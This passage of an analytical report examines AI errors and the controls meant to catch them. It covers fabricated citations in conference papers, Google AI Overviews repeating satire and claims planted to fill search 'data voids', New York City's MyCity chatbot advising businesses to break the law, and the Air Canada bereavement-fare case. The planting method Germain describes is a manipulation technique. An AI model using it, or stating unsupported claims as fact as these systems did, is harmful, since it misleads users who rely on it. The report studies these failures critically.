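On 9 October, after members had challenged the proposal, the chair asked for a clearer rationale, and the letter with the questionable claims came the next day. After the ban, the chair asked for a written report with "robust" information, and the report that came back contained the invented match. These requests, like Castel's order to produce the missing opinions in Mata, allowed the people whose evidence was in doubt to answer with more text. A request for the source of each claim would have been harder to satisfy.

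Outsiders again started the correction. The Sunday Times obtained a leaked copy of the report, asked the Dutch police about it, and reported in November that the police did not recognise parts of it. Without the leak, the errors might have stayed inside the group, so a risk analyst should be reluctant to count public scrutiny as a safeguard for confidential papers.

### Fabricated references in accepted papers

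Academic peer reviewers can miss fabricated citations even though they know the literature. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) examines 100 fabricated citations in papers accepted by the 2025 Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a leading machine-learning conference. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper.

The count comes from GPTZero, a company that sells AI detection. Its software scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers and flagged any reference it could not verify through web searches, academic databases or the reference's own link. Staff then checked each flagged reference to rule out obscure archival sources and gaps in the indexes. This left 100 probable hallucinations in 53 papers, or about 1.1% of the papers scanned. GPTZero has a commercial interest in a high count, though the human check should have removed most of the false alarms.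 The true number would be higher if the software missed any fabrications.

Calculating a miss rate for peer review would require the number of all submitted papers with fabricated references, but the 53 exclude any that reviewers rejected after spotting one. The count does show that several experts can approve a paper without any of them stopping a fabricated reference.

This is not very surprising, because conferences ask reviewers whether a paper is sound, clear, original and significant. A reviewer may notice that an important earlier work is missing, or recognise a false description of a paper she knows. But she has little reason to look up the fortieth reference, which supports a remark in the introduction.

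Spot checks would often miss invented references. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) finds that most affected papers at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) contain only a few. If a paper has 50 references, two of them invented, a reviewer who looks up five at random has about a 19% chance of checking at least one of the invented ones. Three reviewers who each choose their own five would raise that chance to 47%, with up to fifteen searches. Looking up all 50 once takes more work but would catch both, provided the searcher can tell a nonexistent paper from an obscure one.

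### Telling fabrications from ordinary mistakes

A count of AI-fabricated references could include many ordinary mistakes. Scholars misspelled names and copied wrong page numbers long before chatbots existed, and software that fails to match a reference does not identify why.

*Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports a hand check of 464 suspicious references in papers on computing education. Its authors classified only 30, in 14 papers, as hallucinated. One of these listed prominent scholars who had not written the cited paper, or any paper together that year. The authors used a deliberately strict standard and call their figure a lower bound, so the other 434 are not all genuine. Still, counting all 464 as fabrications could have overstated the problem fifteenfold.

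The candidates in *HalluCitation Matters* also needed confirmation. In one group of papers with suspicious references, nearly three in four actually contained a hallucinated reference.

The trend over time is better evidence that AI is responsible. *Testing Our Foundations* found verifiable hallucinations only in the most recent papers. If its criteria had been catching ordinary carelessness, it should have found cases in older papers too. At the ACL conferences, the number of affected papers rose from 20 in 2024 to 275 in 2025. Growth in the total number of papers is unlikely to explain such a steep increase.

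*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that a much larger study of biomedical papers, by Topaz and colleagues in The Lancet, found a fabricated reference in one paper in 2,828 in 2023 and one in 277 in early 2026. If every case in 2023 was a human mistake, and people went on making such mistakes at the same rate, human error would explain only roughly a tenth of the cases in early 2026.

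The 1.1% rate at NeurIPS is about three times the biomedical figure, but the methods differ too much to conclude that machine-learning researchers are more careless. Topaz and colleagues verified only references with a standard identifier, about 97 million of 126 million, and an invented reference may well have none. They found 4,046 fabricated references, about one in 24,000 of those they verified. For a reader who relies on a whole paper, the rate per paper is more relevant.

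None of the studies shows that a paper's results are wrong because one of its references is invented. A reviewer with three hours will probably do more good by examining the experiments than by searching for titles. The sensible response is to stop assuming that reviewers check references and to give that job to someone else. Software could make the first pass, but if the ratio in *Testing Our Foundations* is typical, a person would have to check about fifteen suspicious references for each one that proves fabricated.

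Conferences could leave most of this checking to authors by asking them for a copy, or at least the first page, of every cited work that the software cannot find. An author who has read the work should be able to supply it quickly. The organisers would then need to investigate only those that authors cannot supply.

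## Answers grounded in web pages: Google AI Overviews

In most of the cases so far, a language model wrote a text and someone was supposed to check it against sources afterwards. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above the links on many search results pages, rely instead on grounding in web pages to prevent false statements.

### From a query to a summary with links

Google began showing AI Overviews to everyone in the United States in May 2024. When someone types a query, Google's software decides whether a summary would help and whether it is likely to be good enough to show. If so, the search system retrieves pages on the subject, a version of Google's Gemini model summarises them, and the user sees the summary with links. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) notes that Google does not publish its criteria for showing an overview. Outsiders also don't know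 exactly what text the model receives, so they can only compare the finished summary with the pages it links to.

Later that month, after users had shared some embarrassing answers, Google published a statement describing the control. It said that overviews were "built to only show information that is backed up by top web results", and so generally did not hallucinate as other language model products might. It attributed most errors to the system misreading the query or a page, or to a lack of good information. Because Google made this claim publicly after the errors, it is better evidence of what Google wanted people to rely on than of what its engineers believed before launch. But Google was still making the claim in a 2025 company document, which Xu and colleagues quote.

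The phrase "backed up by top web results" combines three properties, and an answer can have some of them without the rest. Retrieval succeeds if the search finds pages that deal with the question. Support means that one of those pages says what the answer says. Source reliability means that the page can be trusted on that question. An answer can also be true without any of these, because the model may have learned the fact in training.

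### Rocks and glue

The best-known failure was the answer to "How many rocks should I eat?" In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain recalled Google answering that geologists at Berkeley recommend at least one small rock a day. According to Fortune (2024), a reporter who tried a similar query was told instead that "the right rocks" contain minerals important for health.

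The geologists came from an article in The Onion, a satirical newspaper. The Journal reports that the overview cited a copy of the text on the website of ResFrac, a company that makes software for simulating hydraulic fracturing. Defector found that ResFrac had posted the story three years earlier with a link to the original.

The overview failed on source reliability, because the page it relied on was a joke. Retrieval worked, since the search found a page on exactly the user's question, which was whether to eat rocks. The page also supported the answer, and Google itself wrote that the overview "faithfully linked to one of the only websites that tackled the question". Grounding could not catch this error, because a test that compared the answer with its linked page would have passed it. Google's claim that overviews generally don't hallucinate held true in this case, but that didn't help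 the user.

The copy on ResFrac's site may have made the joke harder to filter out. A list of satirical websites would include The Onion but not a maker of engineering software, which might look like a good source on geology. ResFrac may well be reliable on fracturing, so a rating for the whole site would not have shown whether this page could be trusted.

The advice to put glue on pizza so the cheese would stick came from an 11-year-old joke on the forum site Reddit, according to AOL's *How Google’s malfunctioning AI risks ruining the internet*. People reading a forum can usually tell from the tone and the replies that someone is joking, but a summary leaves those out. GeekWire reports that another overview repeated a made-up story from The Needling, a Seattle satire site, for a few days before the answer changed.

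### Data voids and why the tests missed them

Google blamed the rocks answer on a "data void", a topic on which little high-quality content exists. Almost nobody had searched for how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, and hardly anyone had written about it seriously. A ranking system orders the available pages, so if the only page on a question is a joke, it ranks first. The glue answer is harder to explain this way, because there is plenty of sensible advice about pizza online. In that case, the system seems to have chosen a bad page over better ones.

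Before launch, Google had evaluated the feature on samples of typical queries and on a proportion of live search traffic. Such tests measure well how often common questions go wrong, but they rarely include unusual ones. Suppose that for one query in a million the only relevant page is a joke. A test on 10,000 typical queries would have about a 1% chance of including such a query. Google handles billions of queries a day, so people would still type thousands of them daily. Good results on typical queries are also weak evidence about rare ones, because typical queries have many decent pages to draw on.

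A trial on live traffic probably did include some data voids, but someone has to notice a wrong answer, and staff can't read them all. Google also used red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad answers. That was the most suitable method for finding this sort of error, though the statement does not describe what the testers tried.

Users found the errors quickly after launch, partly because some were looking for them. Their screenshots are poor evidence of how common the errors were. Google said that many of the screenshots were fake, including some that showed dangerous advice on smoking during pregnancy and on depression.

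### What Google changed

Google announced more than a dozen technical changes, including better detection of nonsensical queries that should not get an overview and limits on the use of satire. It also reduced the use of forum posts and other user-generated content where they could produce misleading advice, and it restricted overviews for some kinds of query, with extra limits for health.

These changes affect which pages the system may use and whether it answers at all, which are the right things to change in response to the rocks error. They don't make a summary match its sources more closely, and Google did not publish measurements of how well they worked.

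In spring 2026, Xu and colleagues found that 14% of the links in overviews led to social media and similar platforms, compared with 41% of the ordinary first-page results for the same queries. This is consistent with the promised limit, but there is no comparable figure from before the change, and YouTube was still the site that overviews cited most.

Google had also said that it aims not to show overviews for hard news. Late in 2025, however, a Toronto data analyst asked when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. According to *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a New York Times article syndicated in the Miami Herald, the overview stated that there were no credible reports of his death. A link to a Daily Mail article about the death appeared directly beneath it.

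### Germain's invented hot dog championship

In February 2026, Germain tested whether someone could fill a data void on purpose. He published an article on his own website, "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs", in which he ranked himself first, based on a South Dakota contest that never took place. Within a day, Google and ChatGPT were repeating it as fact. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that Google's AI Overviews reproduced his text almost word for word, and that search interest in the subject had been flat.

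Like the answer about rocks, this one matched a relevant page, but this time the page's author wanted the system to find it. People have long manipulated search rankings, but an ordinary search result would have shown that the claim came from Germain's own website, and a reader would have had reason to doubt it. An overview presents the claim in Google's words, so the reader has to follow the link to learn who made it.

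Google's spokesman Ned Adriance told the Times that overviews use the same protections that keep most spam out of search results, and that most such examples are "unrealistic searches that people wouldn’t actually do". He has a point about the hot dogs, since few people will ever ask and the answer is unlikely to harm anyone. But rare searches are easy to manipulate because they have few competing pages. Gizmodo also relays examples from Germain's reporting that people plausibly do search for, such as the best hair transplant clinics in Turkey and the best companies for gold retirement accounts. The answers came from the promoted companies' own press releases. These are selected examples and don't show how often such answers appear.

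Gizmodo later found that the overview for the hot dog question no longer named any journalist. But Germain had also made up a list of traffic police officers famous for hula-hooping, and when Kendra Pierre-Louis searched for them while interviewing him for Scientific American, the overview presented them as real. By then, Google had told Germain that it knew about the problem and was working on it.

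Planting a false article does not always work. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to take Germain's title with her own article and failed. Germain thinks his claim had an advantage because several other pages mentioned it, including his BBC article explaining that it was false. If he is right, debunking a false claim can make a system that counts mentions more likely to repeat it.

The wording of a query can also affect the overview. ČT24's *Přehledy od AI v Googlu mohou podporovat šíření konspirací, popsala studie* describes a study in which researchers at Queensland University of Technology collected overviews for a week in January 2026, comparing neutral queries with queries worded as a conspiracy believer might word them. The overviews generally rejected conspiracy claims about "chemtrails", an old theory about aircraft vapour trails, but some overviews about "15-minute cities",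 a planning idea that some people see as a surveillance plot, repeated claims about controlling residents. A possible explanation is that more web pages debunk the older theory. Google replied that overviews, like ordinary search, try to match web content to the words in the query.

ČT24 also reports that a Munich court has held Google liable for false claims in AI Overviews. Engadget covered the ruling in June in *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (Bonk, 2026).

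### Why one violation in 7 million is not an error rate

In its 2024 statement, Google reported finding a content policy violation on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries for which an overview appeared. This figure covers only policy violations, so it is much narrower than an error rate.

A policy violation is an answer that is potentially harmful, obscene or otherwise prohibited, so an overview that gives the wrong year for a museum's opening would not count. The figure includes only violations that Google found. Google mentions monitoring feedback and outside reports, but does not estimate how many violations nobody noticed. Because the figure counts unique queries, a question that a million people ask counts once. The figure therefore doesn't measure what share of the answers people saw were bad.

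Google said the accuracy of AI Overviews was "on par" with that of featured snippets, an older feature that displays key information from a web page above the search results. It did not give an accuracy rate for either.

### The Oumi analysis

In April 2026 the New York Times published an estimate of the overviews' error rate by Oumi, a start-up it had asked to test them. Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025, when the most complex questions went to the Gemini 2 model, and again in February 2026, after Google had moved to Gemini 3. The share of accurate answers rose from 85% to 91%. But the Times also reported that, among the accurate answers, the share whose links did not fully support them rose from 37% to 56%.

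*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes a test of AI Overviews on questions from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with known answers that OpenAI compiled. Software took a screenshot of each overview, converted it to text, and collected the passages the overview linked to. OpenAI's GPT-5 checked whether the overview answered the question correctly, and Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, checked whether the linked passages supported each claim.

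The support figures are based on far fewer searches than the headline number. Oumi assessed support for only 1,609 of the February overviews because it left out any whose linked passages it could not locate. Its comparison of the two models uses just 158 queries.

| Result on the same 158 queries | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 11% | 6% |
| Correct, with every claim supported | 52% | 38% |
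| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 37% | 56% |

The 37% and 56% in the table are shares of all overviews, but the Times described them as shares of correct overviews, which would be about 42% and 60%. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the rise, but with 158 queries its size is uncertain by roughly ten percentage points either way.

An overview rated "unsupported" can still be correct, and its answer to the user's question may even be supported. Oumi checked only the main answer for accuracy but checked every claim for support, so one unsupported aside was enough to fail an overview. It also compared claims with the linked passage rather than the whole page, so the missing support might appear further down.

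Adriance said the study had "serious holes", objecting that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and does not reflect what people search for. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about three percentage points of their scores on a corrected version that Google made. This answers the first objection reasonably well, but not the second. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that SimpleQA includes only questions that at least one AI model had already failed to answer correctly, which should make the error rate higher than for ordinary searches. It also notes that the study did not test whether people would have done better with ordinary search results.

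The Times also said that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. That estimate deserves little weight, because it applies the error rate for deliberately hard questions to all of Google's 5 trillion searches a year. Many of those searches do not produce an overview. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that 51.5% of a representative set of real queries produced one.

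Oumi has a commercial interest in finding a high rate of unsupported claims, because it sells a platform for building models like HallOumi, which detect them. Its report on the study also invites readers to sign up. HallOumi++ was not available to the public when the report appeared, so outsiders could not repeat the test exactly. Oumi did check its judges by hand, but the example it gives covers only 25 overviews.

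According to the Times, Google's own tests found that Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time without search. The two tests are not strictly comparable, but the lower error rate with search, 9%, suggests that retrieval prevents many errors.

The published examples also show that overviews can fail in different places. All five answers below are false.

| Answer in the overview | What the linked pages contained | Support | Source reliability |
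|---|---|---|---|
| People should eat a small rock every day | The same advice, as satire | Yes | No |
| Germain won a hot dog eating contest | The same claim, which he had invented | Yes | No |
| There is no record of Yo-Yo Ma in the Classical Music Hall of Fame | His name, on the organisation's own list | No | Yes |
| The river west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, is the Neuse | The correct name, Little River, on a tourism site | No | Yes |
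| Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987 | No date on Facebook, an inexact one on a travel blog, and both 1986 and 1987 on Wikipedia | In part | Doubtful |

A support test would catch the answers about Yo-Yo Ma and the river, but it would pass the rocks and the hot dogs.

### Independent audits from 2026

Xu and colleagues used searches that were trending on Google, which avoided the problem of artificial questions. Between 13 March and 21 April 2026 they ran 55,393 of these searches and got 7,583 overviews. They split the overviews into 98,020 claims and had a language model compare each claim with the full text of the cited pages. The model agreed with human reviewers on 98 of a sample of 100 verdicts.

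The cited pages did not support 11% of the claims. For 7% of all claims, no cited page mentioned the point. A cited page contradicted another 2.7%, and for 1.4% the cited pages disagreed with each other. One overview stated that the Artemis II mission would orbit the Moon, but according to a cited page, it would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Another overview stated that Coachella festival tickets were available from the seller AXS, but none of its cited pages mentioned this. The study does not show that the ticket claim is false.

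The true rate is probably lower than 11%. The researchers did not read social media or video pages. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather answers also counted as errors when the forecast page had changed before the software saved it.

Oumi found a much higher rate, with a third of claims unsupported, but it used harder questions and compared claims with shorter passages. The studies look closer when whole answers are counted. Xu and colleagues found that 42% of overviews had support for every claim, and 39% of Oumi's were both correct and fully supported. The overviews in Xu and colleagues' larger study contained about 13 claims each, compared with three in Oumi's, and a longer answer is more likely to include an unsupported claim. A risk analyst using any of these figures therefore needs to know whether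 it counts claims or whole answers.

Xu and colleagues also found almost no correlation between the credibility of the cited sites and the share of claims they supported. Choosing better sources would help Google with cases like the rocks, but it would not necessarily make the model better at summarising those sources.

The studies also cast some doubt on the phrase "top web results". In the trending searches, nearly 30% of the sites cited in an overview did not appear on the first page of ordinary results. Grossman and colleagues found that, on average, only 18% of the individual pages in either list appeared in both. The sites missing from the first page were, if anything, slightly more credible in Xu's ratings, so the mismatch is not evidence that overviews use worse sources. But people who read "top web results" would probably think of the results they can see. Grossman and colleagues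 also found that the overviews' sources varied more than ordinary results when they repeated a query, so one good answer does not guarantee that the next user will get the same one.

The results are considerably worse for health questions. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) submitted 3,611 questions to Google in mid-September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, a test set with grading criteria written by physicians. The researchers estimate that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements that carried a citation. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The overview included an instruction to keep the child awake that appeared on none of the cited pages.

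Xu and colleagues had found support for about 95% of claims in health overviews. But they had only 74 such overviews, and these answered trending searches, whereas HealthBench questions are often long and detailed. The checking tools also differed. Agnoli and colleagues used the public version of HallOumi, which agreed with human coders on 81 of 100 statements. In 16 of the 19 disagreements, it rejected a statement that the humans considered supported. The 56.7% already includes a correction for this, but Oumi's support figures could be too low if HallOumi++ also tends to reject supported statements.

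Some health overviews had no links. This happened most often for questions judged high-risk, meaning that a poor answer could do the most harm. Links were missing from 17.6% of overviews for those questions and from 6.4% for low-risk ones. Without a cited page to compare the answer with, neither a user nor an auditor can check whether a source supports it.

Agnoli and colleagues also tested whether better-supported answers were more accurate by the physicians' criteria, and found no relation. Both measurements relied on automated graders, whose mistakes could hide a weak relation, but a strong one should still have been visible in a sample of this size. A high support score is therefore not a good reason to assume that the medical advice is right.

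## Answers grounded in official pages: New York City's MyCity chatbot

Google's system could retrieve a joke because it searched the open web. One possible remedy is to let a model answer only from documents written by a responsible body. New York City tried this with a chatbot for business owners. The chatbot ran on Microsoft's Azure AI services and drew on more than 2,000 of the city's business web pages. Mayor Eric Adams announced it on 16 October 2023, though the city's auditors date the launch to September.

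In the NYC Mayor's Office's *Transcript* (2023) of the event, Adams warned that searching the whole internet brings back misinformation. To prevent this, he said, the city would keep users within "what we know is accurate information" so that they would get the right answers. The press release, NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use* (2023), also promised "trusted information", including on how to avoid violations and fines.

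Adams said this before anyone had reported errors, so it is fairly good evidence of what the city relied on, though he was also promoting the chatbot. His argument leaves out that accurate pages produce an accurate answer only if one of them contains the relevant rule, the search finds it, and the model applies it correctly.

### What reporters asked

In March 2024 the news outlet The Markup, with the local newsrooms Documented and THE CITY, published *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law*, a test of the bot. Rosalind Black of Legal Services NYC, a legal aid group, then tried the bot herself and found the two errors in the last rows of the table.

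| Question | The bot's answer | The rule |
|---|---|---|
| Can an employer take a cut of workers' tips? | Yes | Employers may not take any part of a tip |
| Must landlords accept tenants with housing vouchers? | No | They must, with narrow exceptions |
| Can a restaurant refuse cash? | Yes, no regulation requires it to accept cash | A 2020 city law requires businesses to accept cash |
| Can a funeral home conceal its prices? | Apparently yes | The Federal Trade Commission forbids it |
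| Can a landlord lock out a tenant? | Yes | Not once the tenant has lived there for 30 days |
| Are there limits on residential rents? | No | Many apartments are rent-stabilised |

An owner who followed these answers could have broken the law. The bot made similar errors in other languages. The Markup chose its examples and did not count correct answers, so its test does not measure how often the bot was wrong. The city replied that the bot had given thousands of people "timely, accurate answers", which could also be true.

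### The answer about tips, step by step

The answer about tips is the best one to examine because the bot cited a source, which according to Quartz was the city's Payroll and Tip Reporting information. Quartz asked the bot about tips as well and got a similar answer, so this was probably not an isolated case.

It is unclear whether the collection contained the ban on taking tips. The city did not publish a list of the pages or the passages the bot retrieved for this answer. The Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI), which ran the bot, later described the original material as guidance on opening and operating small businesses, with information on local taxes, registration, licensing and training, but did not mention wage law. In the launch announcement, the city promised pages on complying with regulations. However, Quartz cites New York State's Department of Labor for the rule on tips,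 and a city page might only have linked to it.

The search apparently found something about tips, but the cited page's title suggests that it covers how an employer reports tips, not who may keep them. The bot may also have retrieved other passages that it did not cite.

A city page is very unlikely to have told employers they could take a cut of workers' tips, so the model probably supplied the "yes" itself. The error may have come from a related rule, the tip credit, which lets some employers count tips towards the minimum wage. The New York City Bar Association's *Tipped Employees* gives a minimum wage of $15 an hour for food service workers in the city, made up of $10 in cash wages and $5 in tip credit, though these figures are now out of date. The employer saves $5 an hour because customers tip, but the worker keeps the tips. A model could easily confuse that with permission to take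 some of them.

These explanations call for different repairs.

| What may have gone wrong | What would have helped |
|---|---|
| No page in the collection stated the ban | Adding it, or declining to answer |
| A page stated the ban, but the search missed it | Better retrieval |
| The search found the tip credit, and the model took it for permission | Checking the answer against the passage |
| The search found the ban, and the model contradicted it | Checking the answer against the passage |
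| A city page was wrong or misleading | Correcting the page |

The first three seem more likely than the last two. A model can contradict a plain sentence in its prompt, but it is unlikely to do so readily, and a false official page would be an odd coincidence alongside so many other errors. OTI could have settled the question by checking which passages the search had returned.

The chatbot cited an official page that probably did not support its answer, which is nearly the reverse of what happened with Google's answer about eating rocks. Comparing the "yes" with the cited page would probably have caught the error.

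### Answers that no rule exists

Several of the bot's wrong answers claimed that no rule existed. It said that no regulation requires businesses to accept cash, that no restriction limits rents, and that no regulation covers telling staff about schedule changes. Official pages are a poor basis for such answers. A page can establish that a rule exists by stating it, but to conclude that no rule exists, the bot would need a page that said so or a collection that covered all the law on the subject. The 2,000 pages for small businesses did not cover all of it.

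When the search finds no rule, the correct answer is that it found none. The model may instead have answered as if a rule missing from its pages didn't exist, or relied on its training data, which may have included text from before the 2020 cash law. Either would explain these answers, and nothing the city published shows which happened.

The housing questions suggest how a chatbot limited to official sources could still miss an official rule. According to the page hosting the bot, the bot used information from the Department of Small Business Services. The rule that landlords may not refuse vouchers is on a different agency's website, in the NYC Commission on Human Rights' *Source of Income Discrimination*. If the bot's collection left out the Commission's pages, restricting it to trusted sources excluded the page a landlord needed, which a Google search would probably have found.

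Even with that page, the model would have had to apply it. A 2023 guide by the Commission tells tenants' advocates that there are only two exceptions for small landlords. The Markup describes an exception for small buildings where the landlord or the landlord's family lives. A good answer would therefore be "yes, unless" followed by the exceptions, so that the landlord could tell whether one applied. A model that retrieved only the exceptions might answer "no", which would be right for a few landlords. Officials write such pages to state a rule for everyone, so even a trustworthy page doesn't ensure that a model will apply the rule correctly to one person's building.

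### The same question, asked ten times

The bot's answer about vouchers also varied. It once correctly told a reporter that landlords had to accept them. When ten Markup staff members asked the same question, all ten got a "no". Quartz asked about rental assistance after the story appeared and got a "yes", though the city may have changed something by then.

Ten wrong answers in a row suggest that "no" was the usual reply at the time. If the bot had been equally likely to answer "yes" or "no", a set of ten answers would all have been wrong only about once in a thousand times. But a tester who asked only once could have received the correct answer, as one reporter did, and marked the voucher question as passed.

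When a chatbot's answers to the same question vary, testers can easily miss rare errors. If a bot answers a question wrongly 20% of the time, a single trial has an 80% chance of missing the problem, and ten trials still have about an 11% chance of missing it. A pre-release test therefore needs to repeat each important question, preferably in the different wordings real users would choose.

### The pilot label, the warnings and correction after release

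As further controls, the city called the bot a pilot and the site a beta. A small note on the page warned of incorrect, harmful or biased content, and another sentence suggested verifying answers through the links. According to The Markup, the bot often gave answers without any links, so readers could not check those answers this way.

A pilot can be a good control if it limits who is exposed or if someone examines the results before it expands. The MyCity pilot was open to anyone who visited the site. The city added new subject matter in March 2025, and OTI told auditors later that year that it had no plans to take the bot out of beta, a label that served mainly to warn users to expect mistakes.

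Little evidence survives of testing before the launch. At the announcement, the city's technology chief, Matt Fraser, said the city had used the business community to make sure the site was right. One member of that community described taking part in "usability testing". Business owners can judge whether a site is easy to use and whether an answer is clear, but they would be using the bot to learn rules they did not already know, so they might not notice a wrong answer.

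The city's main defence was that it would correct errors as they came to light. It invited users to report inaccuracies and rate the bot from one to five stars, and it planned to review questions to improve the answers. But the users best placed to report a false answer often can't tell that it is false. A business owner who hopes to keep part of his workers' tips, and is wrongly told that he may, has reason to give the bot five stars.

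Some users noticed errors. Andrew Rigie, who heads the restaurant association NYC Hospitality Alliance and had praised the portal in the launch press release, told The Markup that a business owner had alerted him to inaccuracies. He had also seen some himself. But the public correction began with reporters, five months after the launch.

Correcting a bot after release can protect only later users. It comes too late to be a control for a business owner who got the wrong answer in November and has since set a policy on tips. Nobody knows whether anyone acted on the false answers, and the city's plan to delete most user data within 30 days would have made it hard to find out.

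### Why officials kept it online

Days after the story, the city decided to leave the bot on its website (Offenhartz, 2024, *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law*). Adams told a press conference that he had given the whole story to the team to fix. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* also reports that his chief adviser, Ingrid Lewis-Martin, compared the bot to the early days of the online map service MapQuest, which she said had made bad mistakes too and was now almost perfect.

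Real users ask questions that testers do not think of, so releasing a chatbot can expose failures that testing misses. But a driver who follows a wrong map usually finds out within minutes, while an employer who takes workers' tips on the chatbot's advice may not find out until a worker files a complaint. The city could have learned from real questions while staff checked the answers before users saw them, or while it blocked questions on wages and housing.

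Kevin Kim, the small business commissioner, had set a much stricter standard at a panel in March. Citing a false answer about refunds from Air Canada's chatbot, he said, "That can't happen to government". He thought the city could not risk losing trust even once. He also said that the bot had "garnered trust". Trust is not evidence of accuracy, and it makes any false answer more dangerous.

Julia Stoyanovich, a professor at New York University, called the decision to leave the bot online "reckless and irresponsible", according to NYU Tandon's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*. She objected that the city was releasing unproven software without oversight. Black thought the city should take the bot down if it could not run it responsibly and accurately. Rigie commended the city for trying but wanted the errors fixed as soon as possible.

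The critics have the better argument about the weeks after the story. By then the city could no longer say it did not know that the bot was giving illegal advice on common questions, and the city had no tested fix. It strengthened the warnings, telling users not to treat answers as legal or professional advice, but the bot still answered yes when The Markup asked whether it was suitable for professional business advice.

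At a council hearing in October 2024, OTI's Alex Foard said that upgraded models had reduced errors. He did not run the tool, had no figures with him, and could not describe the tests done before launch, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Council member Bottcher questions OTI about city's small business chatbot accuracy* (2024).

### What the Comptroller's audit found

Firmer evidence came from an audit by the New York City Comptroller, the city's elected financial watchdog. *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's MyCity System*, published on 30 December 2025, covers the whole MyCity portal, of which the chatbot was a small part, and concludes that the chatbot could not consistently provide accurate information.

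In most of the audit's examples, the bot failed to answer. Auditors asked whether a restaurant could leave its trash five feet from the property line, and the bot replied that it had no information. When they asked again, it gave a detailed answer. Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the response. OTI's own review of 48 questions that the bot should have answered found that the bot had failed to answer 23 about government services.

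These failures are less dangerous than telling an employer to take workers' tips, because a person who gets no answer can ask somewhere else. They may also be a side effect of the city's attempts to fix the bot. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the city improved some answers but also appeared to limit the questions the bot would take. A bot that refuses more questions will give fewer false answers, but it is no longer useful if it refuses too many.

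OTI disputed the audit in a written response that the Comptroller published with it, claiming accuracy above 95% every week and "nearly zero hallucinations". The auditors objected that OTI had divided by the number of prompts recorded instead of the larger number of questions asked. Dividing by the larger number would put accuracy in August 2025 between 84.8% and 92.7%. The auditors did not explain why the two counts differ. If the missing prompts left no record to assess, the auditors' method counts them all as inaccurate answers, which may be too harsh.

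Both figures also depend on OTI's own judgement of which answers were accurate. The auditors had reason to doubt that judgement, since OTI's August report recorded no inconsistent responses and they easily found some. An employer could learn little about the risk of illegal advice even from an accurate average, because a wrong trash collection day and a wrong rule on tips each count as one error.

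The auditors and OTI disagree about user feedback mostly because they use different denominators. In July and August 2025, people asked more than 2,200 questions and left 70 ratings, 50 of them negative. The auditors put dissatisfaction at 71% of those ratings, while OTI put negative feedback at around 2.25% of all responses. Fifty out of 2,200 is about 2.3%, so the two sides seem to be describing much the same complaints. The auditors rightly object that users who left no rating were not necessarily satisfied. But people with a grievance may be more likely to leave a rating, so 71% is not a fair estimate for all users either.

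The audit also does not show whether the city ever fixed the errors that made the bot famous in 2024. The auditors say they retested problematic answers from media reports, but they do not give the results for tips or vouchers.

OTI rejected a recommendation to run structured tests for flaws in the bot, saying that it already did so and reviewed responses weekly. It supplied a one-page summary as evidence that it had tested the bot in 2023, but the auditors could not tell from the summary whether anyone had tested for inaccurate answers.

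### Closure

Zohran Mamdani succeeded Adams as mayor in January 2026. That month, while discussing a $12 billion budget gap, he called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said that cutting it could save money. His spokeswoman, Dora Pekec, confirmed that the city would take it down. She said a member of his transition team had seen the reporting by The Markup and THE CITY and suggested the saving to him.

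Mamdani put the cost at around half a million dollars and acknowledged that saving it would not close the gap. The Markup puts the cost of building the bot's foundations at nearly $600,000, but it was unclear how much the city spent on running it. The audit gives no separate cost for the chatbot. Its figure of more than $100 million covers all of MyCity, including the childcare applications, which were its most developed part.

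The bot was offline by 4 February 2026. A notice on its page said that the beta test had ended and directed visitors to the city's main website.

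## Leaving the check to the reader: the Air Canada ruling

New York City told users of its chatbot to verify answers through the links, but many answers had no links. Air Canada's chatbot supplied a link, and the linked page had the correct rule. When a customer acted on the chatbot's wrong answer, the airline argued that the customer could have found the correct one.

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, rejected that argument on 14 February 2024 in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers decided the case from written submissions, without holding a hearing. The customer, Jake Moffatt, had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline.

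### The bereavement fare

Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about the airline's reduced bereavement rate. The bot replied that customers who needed to travel immediately "or have already travelled" could claim the reduced rate by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page titled "Bereavement travel". According to that page, the policy did not cover requests made after the customer had finished travelling.

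Moffatt also telephoned Air Canada that day to ask how big the discount might be. By Moffatt's account, the agent said the fare would be about $380 each way (all amounts here are in Canadian dollars). There is no evidence that the agent said anything about applying afterwards. The call was a chance to catch the error, but Moffatt was calling about the price and had little reason to ask about the deadline after just reading a clear answer about it.

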